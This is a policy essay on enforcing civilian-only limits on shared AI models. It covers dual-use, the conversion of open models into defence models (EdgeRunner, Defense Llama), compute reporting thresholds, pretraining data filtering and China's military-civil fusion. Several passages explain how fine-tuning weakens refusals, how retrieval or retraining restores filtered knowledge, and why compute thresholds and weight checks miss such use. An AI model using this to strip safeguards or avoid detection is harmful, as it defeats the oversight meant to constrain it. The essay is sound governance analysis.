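# Military-civil fusion and the enforcement of civilian-only limits on shared AI models

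## What a civilian-only limit on a shared AI model has to do

A civilian-only limit forbids all military use of an AI model. It can be a treaty clause, a condition of membership or a line in a software licence. Such limits matter most for joint projects, in which several states would pool money, computing power and staff to build advanced AI models. Several proposals for these projects would reserve the results for civilian use.

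Suppose a mid-sized country belongs to a shared AI project and receives the finished model for its hospitals and ministries. Its defence ministry, which also employs clerks, doctors and engineers, wants the model too. Has the country promised to keep the model from the defence ministry? If so, could the other members find out if it broke that promise, and what could they do about it?

The Paris company Mistral AI has agreements to supply both France's civil service and its armed forces. Mistral's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) describes a partnership to equip 10,000 civil servants with the company's assistant, le Chat, and eventually to offer it to all 5.7 million public servants. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral. Marchandon reported for Reuters that the company's models would run on France's own infrastructure and that Mistral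 would fine-tune them. Mistral broke no rule by taking on both customers, but a joint project with a civilian-only limit would have to refuse the armed forces while serving the civil service.

Much of the case for building a shared AI model depends on limiting it to civilian use. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage sketched a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and defined it as a civilian effort. One of his arguments for joining is about security. As the joint project grows, the military AI of a country's rivals should shrink as a share of the world's AI capacity, and governments could then spend less on matching it. But if members pass the model to their armed forces, the project adds to the competition it was meant to reduce, and does so at shared expense. Brundage calls military use "one of the hardest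 parts" of his plan and counts it among the things he is most unsure about.

### What the member would receive

A general-purpose model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of task, civilian and military. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. They feed billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound into a neural network, which consists of simple processing units in connected layers. When the network makes mistakes, the training software adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason smaller states might want to share the expense.

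Training produces a very long list of numbers, the final connection strengths, which engineers call weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The files are also fairly small, which, as *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out, makes a model easier to pass on or steal without anyone noticing.

A recipient can adapt a finished model at a fraction of the original cost by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. Hickey's military example uses the same procedure with different data. Further training on satellite and sensor data may enable a model that already recognises objects in pictures to pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles.

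Distillation can spread a model's abilities even if its owner never released the weights. A developer collects the outputs of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot by itself surpass the best models.

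Owners who want to keep control usually offer hosted access, in which the weights stay on the owner's computers and users send requests over a network. The owner can see the requests, refuse them or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and nobody can recall them after release. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove the safeguards more easily and that outsiders have more trouble monitoring what users do. A joint project could also choose an arrangement between these two, such as placing copies in its members' own secure data centres.

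Open-weight models reduce what a civilian-only limit can achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed models. A defence ministry that the project turns away can download an open-weight model, so the limit denies it only the joint model's lead over the free alternatives. The limit hardly matters if that lead is small. Brundage hopes the lead will be large, which would make the limit much more valuable but also give the ministry more to gain by breaking it.

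### Why one model serves both settings

Arms control specialists call a technology dual-use when it has both civilian and military uses. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s for the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction. Some writers now apply it to anything useful that can also be used for harm, including cybercrime and political manipulation. A civilian-only limit concerns the narrower distinction between civilian and military use, so it would exclude even an army that obeys every law of war.

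Many ordinary goods are dual-use, such as the Toyota pick-up trucks that Boulanin and colleagues note became the favoured vehicles of ISIS. Technologies differ in how much work it takes to change their purpose and in how much of that work an outsider can see. Hickey's example of a technology with a purpose that is easy to see is Aegis, a US missile defence system whose software can handle short- and medium-range missiles but would do poorly at other tasks. By his account, these limits let the US show that the system was meant to counter Iran, and Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it could do little against Russian missiles.

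An observer can't tell from a language model's skills whether its use is civilian or military, because translating, coding, planning and summarising are the same in a hospital and in a military headquarters. Civilian and military customers already want similar things. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* lists the French forces' aims as faster data exploitation, staff work and operational decisions. The BMDS, Germany's digital ministry, describes a planned French-German partnership with Mistral and the software company SAP for public administration. The tools include drafting, invoice sorting, audit checks and "scenario simulation", and drafting and scenarios are also much of an army's staff work.

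Hickey adds that a model that helps with medical diagnosis could be adapted to sort the wounded on a battlefield, one that answers customers could sift intelligence, and one that plans commercial deliveries could plan military supply. He concludes that whether a system is civilian or military "depends on who the user is". This is slightly too broad, because connecting a model to specialised hardware such as a missile battery makes its military purpose clear, and Hickey himself rates hardware as the easiest part of a system to tell apart. The difficulty is in distinguishing an army's desk work from civilian use.

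### Three bans under one name

People who call a project "civilian" can mean quite different things. They may mean that the project itself is barred from military work, so its staff design no weapons and its computers run no military research. Brundage's definition, which refers to building shared infrastructure for civilian purposes, reads most naturally this way. The project's managers can enforce this ban because it covers their own employees and machines, but it doesn't stop a member from giving the finished model to its air force.

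A ban on military use by the members covers that case and binds governments after they have received the model. Brundage's hope of a cheaper, calmer competition depends on such a ban. It is also much harder to enforce, because a breach would take place inside a sovereign state's defence ministry, which the state guards more closely than any other.

A ban on particular military uses would let armies have AI and prohibit only some uses of it. Governments are discussing such a ban for autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human intervention once activated. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report growing support for prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and placing limits on the rest. In 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate an instrument, while others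 held that existing law was enough. After more than ten years of discussion, governments were still arguing over whether the word "lethal" belonged in the description of these weapons. Even a successful treaty would still allow an army to use a joint project's model for logistics, intelligence and planning.

Diplomats have mostly discussed military AI and civilian AI separately. Boulanin and colleagues note that the talks behind the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement, largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military matters were beyond their scope, while the talks on autonomous weapons focused on systems developed for armies. Diplomats therefore have no obvious forum for addressing a defence ministry's use of a civilian model.

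A collaboration could also choose to adopt some of the three bans without the others. Brundage considers dropping the exclusion of military projects and letting the collaboration do defensive military work, whose results it might even share worldwide so that no one gains an offensive advantage. He leaves open whether this would make sense or be feasible. Hickey thinks observers can tell civilian from military more easily than defensive from offensive, and that the second distinction hardly applies to data or computing power. If he is right, allowing defensive work would replace an already unclear limit with an even less clear one.

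### Four questions for any such rule

Cases as different as a software licence and a nuclear inspection can be compared by asking the same questions about each: what use the rule forbids, who holds the technology, how anyone could detect a breach, and what happens if there is one.

A civilian-only limit has to define the forbidden use, either by user or by task, and the two definitions give different answers for a large share of what defence ministries do. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) puts the number of Pentagon workers on GenAI.mil, the department's AI service, at 1.5 million. Writing a report to the legislature is office work that any ministry does. A ban defined by user would forbid it, but a ban on weapons or combat uses would not. Defining the ban by user also creates awkward cases, such as the French navy's hydrographic service, which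 has access under the Mistral agreement and makes charts that merchant ships also use.

How much a civilian-only limit relies on members' good faith depends on who holds the model. A project that hosts its model can close the defence ministry's account. It will find it harder to stop a health ministry from forwarding answers to the military, because it can seldom tell from a request to translate a manual who will read the translation. Once a member has the weights, the project no longer sees that member's requests.

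Comparisons with older arms control suggest that breaches of a civilian-only limit would be hard to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that existing inspection relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, and finds no counterpart for AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear power, where civilian and military programmes also share technology but inspectors can examine plants and flows of material. Defence ministries may not even know themselves whether a breach has occurred. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported on a freedom of information request which showed that the British ministry kept no central record of such use. An inspector who asked for one would get nothing, even if nobody had hidden anything.

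*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because of two properties of general-purpose AI. Outsiders can't easily distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, so inspectors need to look closely. It is also deeply integrated into both armed forces and society, so close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. That conclusion concerns treaties between rivals, though. Unlike a treaty that only restrains both sides, a joint project has something it can offer its members or withhold from them.

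Technical measures might narrow the gap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices, attached to AI chips, that would check what the chips are doing. They might block training on certain dangerous biological data or, more speculatively, detect and lock a chip that is operating a military drone. Flying a drone leaves a distinctive trace, but it is hard to see what such a device would detect in a chip that is summarising documents for a general. The paper also acknowledges that states may trust their intelligence services to find the military sites that matter, in which case they could do without checks on civilian computing.

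Prohibitions that carry no consequences for a breach have a poor record. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, has said it unequivocally opposes the weaponisation of its products, but Boulanin and colleagues note that armies have used them on a massive scale anyway, above all in Ukraine. By the time a drone is misused, the company has already sold it. A joint project that has handed over model weights is in much the same position, except that it can refuse to give the offending member the next model.

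## Turning a general-purpose model into a defence model

EdgeRunner AI, a US company that builds language models for soldiers to run on their own machines, explained in October 2025 how it had made a military model from a free civilian one. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) names the original model, describes the training data and compares the result with GPT-5, then one of the strongest models in the world. Most defence work on AI stays secret, so the paper gives rare evidence of how much effort the conversion takes. The company also has a product to sell, and its claim of "parity" with GPT-5 should be read with some care.

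Scale AI, a data company and defence contractor, had done something similar a year earlier. Its *Defense Llama* (2024) announced a version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, for uses such as planning operations and studying an adversary's weak points. The Intercept (2024) noted that Meta's terms had forbidden military use of Llama until the day of the launch. Yet DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that Scale had been fine-tuning the model over the previous year. Meta took part in the work, so it presumably had no objection. Researchers linked to China's armed forces had reportedly built a tool called ChatBIT on an older Llama model without Meta's approval.

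### From download to finished model

The developer first picks a base model. EdgeRunner took gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. It is small by current standards, with roughly 20 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). FitzGerald and colleagues wanted a small model because an enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the link to it, and because security rules keep classified material off public networks even in peacetime. A model that fits on a laptop avoids both problems. Starting from somebody else's model is also far cheaper than training a new one. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* argues that ready-made models have lowered the barrier to military AI for smaller states.

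EdgeRunner collected military manuals and web pages and used language models to turn them into questions and answers. One model summarised each document. Another wrote question-and-answer pairs from short passages, using the summary as context, and a third graded each pair and kept, repaired or discarded it. The process produced 1.6 million records with very little human writing.

The questions a defence ministry's own staff ask are another source of training data, one that no outsider can match. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026) that EdgeRunner and the US Army had drawn on 1.4 million conversations with CamoGPT, an older military chatbot, to train a successor, after removing off-topic questions and personal details. The new model made up to 37% fewer errors on key military tasks. A ministry that runs a general chatbot for office work is therefore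 also collecting data it could use to train a specialised one.

The developer then fine-tunes the base model on the records. EdgeRunner made more than 40 full runs to find good training settings. With bad settings, the worst model in the paper made about six times as many errors on infantry questions as the final model. The final model was trained on ten passes through the records. At the setting the company recommends, a model trained on a single pass scored within the margin of error of the final model, so much of the extra computing may have made little difference. On six standard tests of general ability, the tuned model did about as well as the original, apart from one mathematics test at the lowest setting, so it was still a general-purpose model that a hospital could have used.

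General models often decline to discuss warfare. Dan Tadross of Scale told DefenseScoop that the models refused some questions about war planning even on classified networks, and that an officer whose model recommends diplomacy in the middle of an exercise will slam the laptop shut. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that further training can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes by accident. A joint project therefore can't rely on refusals to keep a model in civilian use once a member has the weights.

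Document retrieval adds military knowledge without changing the model's weights. When a user asks a question, a program searches a store of files for relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the question. EdgeRunner's software does this on the soldier's own machine and links each answer to the passages it draws on. When a manual changes, someone replaces the file. An inspector who compared a ministry's copy of the weights with the original would find them identical, because all the military material is stored in separate files.

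### How good the result was

FitzGerald and colleagues tested their model on four sets of questions, with answers drawn from doctrine, the official guidance on how US forces operate. They ran both their model and GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, which set how long a model works on a problem before answering. The table shows which model won each comparison, or a tie where the difference could be due to chance.

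| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | tie | tie | EdgeRunner |
| Combat medicine | 446 | tie | tie | GPT-5 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | tie | tie | tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 | EdgeRunner | EdgeRunner |

EdgeRunner's model won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven. The company counts the ties as parity, but at medium effort its model made 32% more errors than GPT-5 on combat medicine and 39% more on cyber operations. Both results count as ties because the tests had so few questions. Only the 5,000-question set is big enough to detect small differences. EdgeRunner's model made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 on that set at medium and high effort, and about 5% more at low effort.

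Three of the four test sets also came from a version of the pipeline that produced the training data. The company removed questions that overlapped with the training records and asked army officers to check the rest. Even so, a model trained on over a million questions from one pipeline may well learn what the expected answers look like. EdgeRunner's wins all came on these three sets, rather than on the cyber set, which a former Army specialist wrote from scratch. Another language model marked all the answers. Outsiders can't check the marking because the company keeps the questions secret on national security grounds, though US service members and civil servants may ask to audit them.

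The paper also does not report how gpt-oss-20b scored on the military tests before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning added. The original model may already have been able to answer many of the questions, since many US manuals are public.

Knowing a manual is also different from having good judgement. One sample question is about the steps an Army publication prescribes for preventing disease in the field, which a soldier could look up. Scale advertised Defense Llama with a question that called for judgement, about which bomb to use on a concrete building. Munitions experts told The Intercept that the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, pointed out that it recommended a type of weapon the US doesn't have. Scale replied that the advertisement was hypothetical and did not represent what the deployed model produces. It published no test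 scores that would show whether the deployed model does better.

### Work that needs no fine-tuning

A general-purpose model can do much of what an army would want without being converted. The vast majority of military work is unclassified, according to Fortune (2026), and consists of routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

General models also do well on subjects that sound far more military. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 commercial and open models, without fine-tuning any of them, on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, both long superseded, got 95.4% right. The weakest model in the published ranking got 81.1%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three options. Like EdgeRunner's tests, these questions mostly measure knowledge of the text of the rules.

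In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 situations from wars since 1945, with names and places removed. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, scored between 0.75 and 0.95 out of 1 depending on the kind of situation, and its advice followed the law of war in 92% of the cases that tested compliance. Three of the nine models also scored the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, so those three models' own scores may be inflated. Li and colleagues conclude that no current model is ready to act on its own in combat, but a model doesn't need to be ready for that to draft a plan for a staff officer to critique.

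Their results also suggest that a defence ministry would have most reason to want a joint project's model for difficult tactical problems. In cities, the closed commercial models scored between 0.71 and 0.80, the large open-weight models about 0.6, and small models of three or four billion parameters less than 0.2. EdgeRunner's model is about five times the size of those small ones and has military training, so it might do better, but nobody has published such a test. A free model on a laptop may be enough for looking things up in manuals.

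US forces have already used a general-purpose model for combat-related work. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* relays an MIT Technology Review report that Anthropic's Claude answers questions in classified settings, including for the analysis of targets in Iran. According to The Decoder, models at that point could read classified data but not learn from it. A rule that only banned members from fine-tuning a shared model for military purposes would have permitted this use.

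### What outsiders could notice

The last stage is installing the model on a closed network. EdgeRunner stored its finished weights at lower precision to save memory. A model of this size produces 262 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on a good desktop graphics card, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet. On a MacBook Air it produces 23, which FitzGerald and colleagues consider fast enough for most purposes. By June 2026, EdgeRunner's AI had gained access to secret US military data, according to Spider's Web's *Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem* (2026).

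Larger models require a data centre, but that does not necessarily make them more visible. The Decoder describes a Pentagon plan to place copies of commercial models in accredited data centres and train them there on classified material. The Pentagon would own the data, and the AI companies' staff would see it only with a security clearance. If a member of a joint project made the same arrangement, the project's own engineers would be unable to observe the training.

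If gpt-oss-20b had been a joint project's model with a civilian-only limit, the other members would know about the breach because EdgeRunner published a paper and advertised a product. A ministry that wanted to hide a breach would not publish a paper about it.

Training does leave one other trace, its use of computing power. Engineers measure this in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it with a simple rule:

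compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer carries out about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, rather larger than EdgeRunner's. Its original training, or pretraining, on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

EdgeRunner doesn't give the length of its records in tokens, but at 1,000 tokens each they would come to 1.6 billion. Fine-tuning the same model on that much text takes

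6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or roughly 1/9,400 as much. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need some 470 hours, so eight such chips would finish in two and a half days. The pretraining would occupy one chip for more than four million hours. Even if the ministry copied EdgeRunner and went through the records ten times, eight chips could do the job in under a month.

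One proposal for a joint AI project includes a reporting threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP. The fine-tuning run is about 1.5 million times smaller than that, and even the example model's pretraining is about 160 times smaller. Counting the two together would still leave the total far below the threshold, because fine-tuning adds only about 0.01%. Document retrieval involves no training, so no training threshold would apply to it.

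Governments could lower the threshold until it caught the fine-tuning, but they would then also receive a report from every hospital that tuned a large model on a similar amount of text. They could not tell from a count of operations whether the data concerned patients or artillery. Governments can use a high threshold to detect that someone is building a new frontier model, but it is a poor way to find out what a ministry does with a finished one.

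### Building the limit into the weights

If nobody can watch the recipient, a joint project could perhaps make the model unfit for military use before handing it over. Researchers have tried something like this for biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) aimed for open-weight models that lack dangerous knowledge of biology and can't easily acquire it later. Most earlier safeguards trained a finished model to suppress what it knew. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the relevant texts before training began, on the theory that it is much harder to teach a model what it never learned than to recover what it was trained to suppress.

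Their filter searched for keywords and let through the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two of them. In one version, they discarded the rest. In another, they used a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples to select which flagged documents to drop from the data for the final stretch of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

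The filtered models matched an otherwise identical unfiltered model on general knowledge. They did no better than chance on a test of hazardous biology that did not let them compare the possible answers side by side. The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, but the filtered models resisted substantially. Safeguards from earlier work had typically failed within several hundred steps.

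Newer research suggests that filtering may work even better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their largest models this caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning that the filtered model was roughly as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Comparisons between methods are still unreliable because researchers use different attacks and different measures of success, according to *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering.

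Medicine is a broad field, so Rathi and Radford's result makes it plausible that a joint project could also filter out most knowledge of military doctrine. But armies mainly need the same general skills as civilian offices, and a model learns those from almost all its training data, so a filter can't remove them for soldiers alone. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies. They base this on other researchers' finding that filtering out toxic text didn't reliably protect against toxic behaviour.

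The missing doctrine would also be easy to restore. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered hazardous questions well when given the relevant text, which document retrieval can supply. Retraining looks feasible too. EdgeRunner's data amounts to five times as much text as the filtered models were given in these tests, assuming 1,000 tokens per record. O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers will struggle to find good data, noting that the research datasets and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make. But a defence ministry writes its own doctrine manuals, so it already has the text it would need.

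A filter against everything military might even do harm, because it would remove the law of war along with the tactics. In Li and colleagues' tests, when models broke the law, it was mostly because they failed to notice that it applied. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without any sign of recognising that hospitals are protected. An army that used a filtered model anyway would get an assistant that also failed to notice when the law applied.

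Another approach keeps the dangerous knowledge in the model but restricts access to it. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the model learns to answer hazardous questions only when the software that runs it adds a special marker, which an ordinary user cannot insert. This could suit a project that offers hosted access, since the project would control the marker and could allow answers on a hazardous subject for a user such as a vaccine laboratory. It gives little protection after the project hands over the weights, because the recipient then runs the software and can add the marker.

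Narrower limits are more likely to hold. The knowledge needed for weapons of mass destruction is precise, comes from a small share of texts and is of no use to most ministries. A joint project could therefore leave it out of the training data without losing much, even if the project no longer tried to keep the model from soldiers. O'Brien and colleagues tested this method only in biology, with models far weaker than the leading ones, but they expect it to work in other fields. It would mainly guard against thieves and others who obtained a leaked copy and had no weapons scientists of their own. A member state with its own laboratories could supply the missing texts. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

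## China's military-civil fusion strategy

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's strategy for moving technology, people and capital between the civilian economy and the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Under a civilian-only limit, China would have to keep one AI model away from the PLA while the rest of its policy encourages the PLA to adopt whatever civilian companies and universities produce.

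Some American officials have argued that any Chinese civilian recipient of a technology is in effect a military one. Many specialists on the PLA think military-civil fusion works much less well than that argument implies. A joint project would need to judge how well the policy works before it gave a model to a Chinese hospital or university.

### How the strategy developed

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace the idea of military-civil fusion to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the term in 2007. Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, the year of his military reforms, according to *現代中国の軍事・安全保障に関する研究フロンティア* (2025), a Japanese survey of research on China's armed forces. In 2017 he set up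 and chaired a central commission to run the strategy.

Deng mainly wanted the defence industry to help the civilian economy. Xi wants technology to move in both directions, and the PLA gains most from "spin-on", the military use of civilian inventions. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI development plan that made military-civil fusion one of its six main tasks. The plan called for regular coordination between universities, companies and defence firms, and for AI to support command decisions, war games and military equipment.

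Officials have since used the term much less in public. Ryan Martinson argues in *The Staged Death of China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (2026) that Beijing kept the policy but dropped the name because it had become an irritant in relations with the United States. McFaul and colleagues consider the reasons unclear but agree that the goals have stayed the same.

The preferred wording is now "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". Xi used this phrase in his report to the 2017 party congress, and it is the title of a chapter in the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030). IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, describes "national strategic integration" as a larger undertaking than military-civil fusion, one that joins the most strategic parts of the economy, the armed forces and the security services. Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, calls it opaque and still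 in its infancy. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how much has changed besides the name.

### China's own account

The Chinese government presents the policy as coordination that benefits both sides. In its current plan (translated in Euclera's *15th Five Year Plan*), it promises to "promote the advancement of both defense capability and economic strength". Civilian and military planners are to share resources and make their technical standards compatible, and major infrastructure is to meet defence needs. The government also promises to improve how the military adopts advanced civilian science.

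Chinese officials have accused American critics of hypocrisy, since the United States also relies on private companies for military technology. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives this complaint some support. Chinese scholars also use the term "military-civil fusion" for the American system, which they regard as the most fused in the world. China has copied parts of that system, including prize competitions like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

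The comparison fairly answers the charge that China's strategy is uniquely sinister. But it doesn't help a joint project, because an American recipient would raise the same concern. The plan's chapter on integration makes no exception for technology that China obtains through international collaboration.

### How civilian AI reaches the PLA

The PLA gets much of its civilian technology through ordinary purchasing. Since 2015 the authorities have built public platforms where the PLA posts what it wants and companies bid. The contracts are often small, but McFaul and colleagues explain that a supplier that does well may get access to contracts the PLA never advertises, which can pay better than civilian sales, and that registered suppliers can also receive subsidies.

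In joint laboratories, companies and defence firms work together before there is a product to buy. The internet company Baidu had a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, and according to reports that CNAS cites, they worked on AI for command and control. Baidu and iFlytek, a speech recognition company, also helped run a machine reading contest meant to improve military intelligence.

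Several hundred Chinese universities take defence funding, teach military students or do research for the PLA. Some of them are among the most international universities in the country. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has signed research agreements with state aircraft and shipbuilding companies, and in 2022 its president spoke proudly of the university's work on military-civil fusion.

Public money also draws companies in. CNAS counted more than 35 military-civil fusion investment funds founded since 2015, with a combined target of over $68.5 billion. That figure probably overstates what companies received, because some funds did not spend all the money they raised or claimed to have raised more than they did. Others may have passed money back to the state defence industry.

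The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is an example of what the government hopes for. A former engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. It later sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, which has flown surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe the sale as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system.

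### What the law requires

Kania and Laskai looked for a law requiring companies in China to "share their technologies with the Chinese military," which Mike Pence had said existed when he was US vice president, and found none. The investor Peter Thiel had cited a constitutional amendment, but he seems to have meant the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members. Its 2017 revision merely lists military-civil fusion among several strategies for members to carry out.

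The laws that do bind companies are broad and vague:

- Article 9 of the 1997 National Defense Law threatens legal consequences for anyone who "refuses to perform national defense obligations". It doesn't define those obligations to include handing over technology.
- Article 11 of the 2015 National Security Law gives citizens and enterprises "duties and obligations to safeguard national security". It sets up no procedure for demanding an invention.
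- Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its subject is intelligence, so it is a poor fit for a general programme of building military products.

An official could stretch any of these laws to cover a demand for a model's weights. But China's legislature put a law to promote military-civil fusion on its agenda in 2012, introduced a draft in 2018 and had made little progress by 2020. Kania and Laskai take this as a sign that the existing laws were inadequate, and Chinese experts have complained that the strategy lacks a proper legal basis.

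The absence of a law compelling companies to hand over technology protects them less in China than it would elsewhere. Kania and Laskai accept that if the Chinese government badly wants a technology, it can force a company to hand it over without a statute. The company has little hope of help from a court or the press. They also describe companies that stalled. The ride-hailing firm Didi answered a regulator's request for user data with paper printouts, and Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give data to the central bank. But these disputes were with civilian agencies, and a demand from the military might be harder to resist.

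### What the PLA bought

McFaul and colleagues, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, investigated who supplies the PLA with AI. They collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the relevant notices, and a person decided when the two disagreed. The researchers found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract. They looked up the ownership and history of the 338 that had won two or more, counting subsidiaries as part of their parent organisations.

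| Supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The old defence industry still leads, but many other firms also win contracts. State-owned firms won 63% of the money, and CETC alone won 90 contracts. Firms that report no state ownership won only about a quarter of the money but nearly half of the contracts. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010. The share of contracts is approximate because the number won by state-owned firms is estimated from their total and average contract values.

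Universities and research institutes won about a quarter of the contracts. Roughly half of those contracts went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with long military ties. Most of the rest went to civilian universities. Tsinghua, one of the world's leading centres of AI research, won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

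A foreign partner could not easily have predicted which universities would win PLA contracts. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker rates Chinese universities by their defence links. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, it rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and it did not list the other eight. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles navigate. A joint project that used the tracker to exclude high-risk universities would still have admitted more than a dozen PLA suppliers.

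The ownership categories are also less reliable than they appear in the table, because they are based on companies' descriptions of themselves. iFlytek Digital, the private supplier with the most contracts (20), was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when the parent reportedly sold its shares, but the ultimate owners after the sale were iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues expect many of the other firms to have informal or hidden ties to the state.

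The study's "AI-related" category includes drones, virtual reality, robotics and data processing, and its keywords for project titles included common words such as "data" and "server". A contract in this category therefore doesn't show that the PLA was buying a general-purpose model. Contracts with a published price totaled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The study doesn't cover classified purchases. It also has no figures from before 2023, so it can't establish that military-civil fusion brought in the newer suppliers, which might have started selling to the PLA anyway as China's technology industry grew.

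### What the PLA asked for

In a second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) started with more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA had published in the same two years. They translated the requests with a language model, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

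The PLA wanted AI in all of these. Many requests were for systems to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA sees as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. One was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to detect American ships and submarines or to produce deepfakes.

Some of the requests are much closer to civilian work. The PLA wanted programs that would gather news, social media and business data and forecast unrest or natural disasters. One request described several large models working together on text, speech, images, video and code. A bank or a foreign ministry might order something very similar, and a vendor could build it on a joint project's model without training that model on anything military.

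Most of the projects had fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which is too little money and time to train a leading model from scratch. A vendor that needed a model with strong language skills would have to adapt an existing one, as EdgeRunner did in the United States. Probasco and colleagues report evidence that the PLA is using Chinese language models trained on American chips. The PLA's smaller suppliers are therefore among the customers that would benefit most from a shared model.

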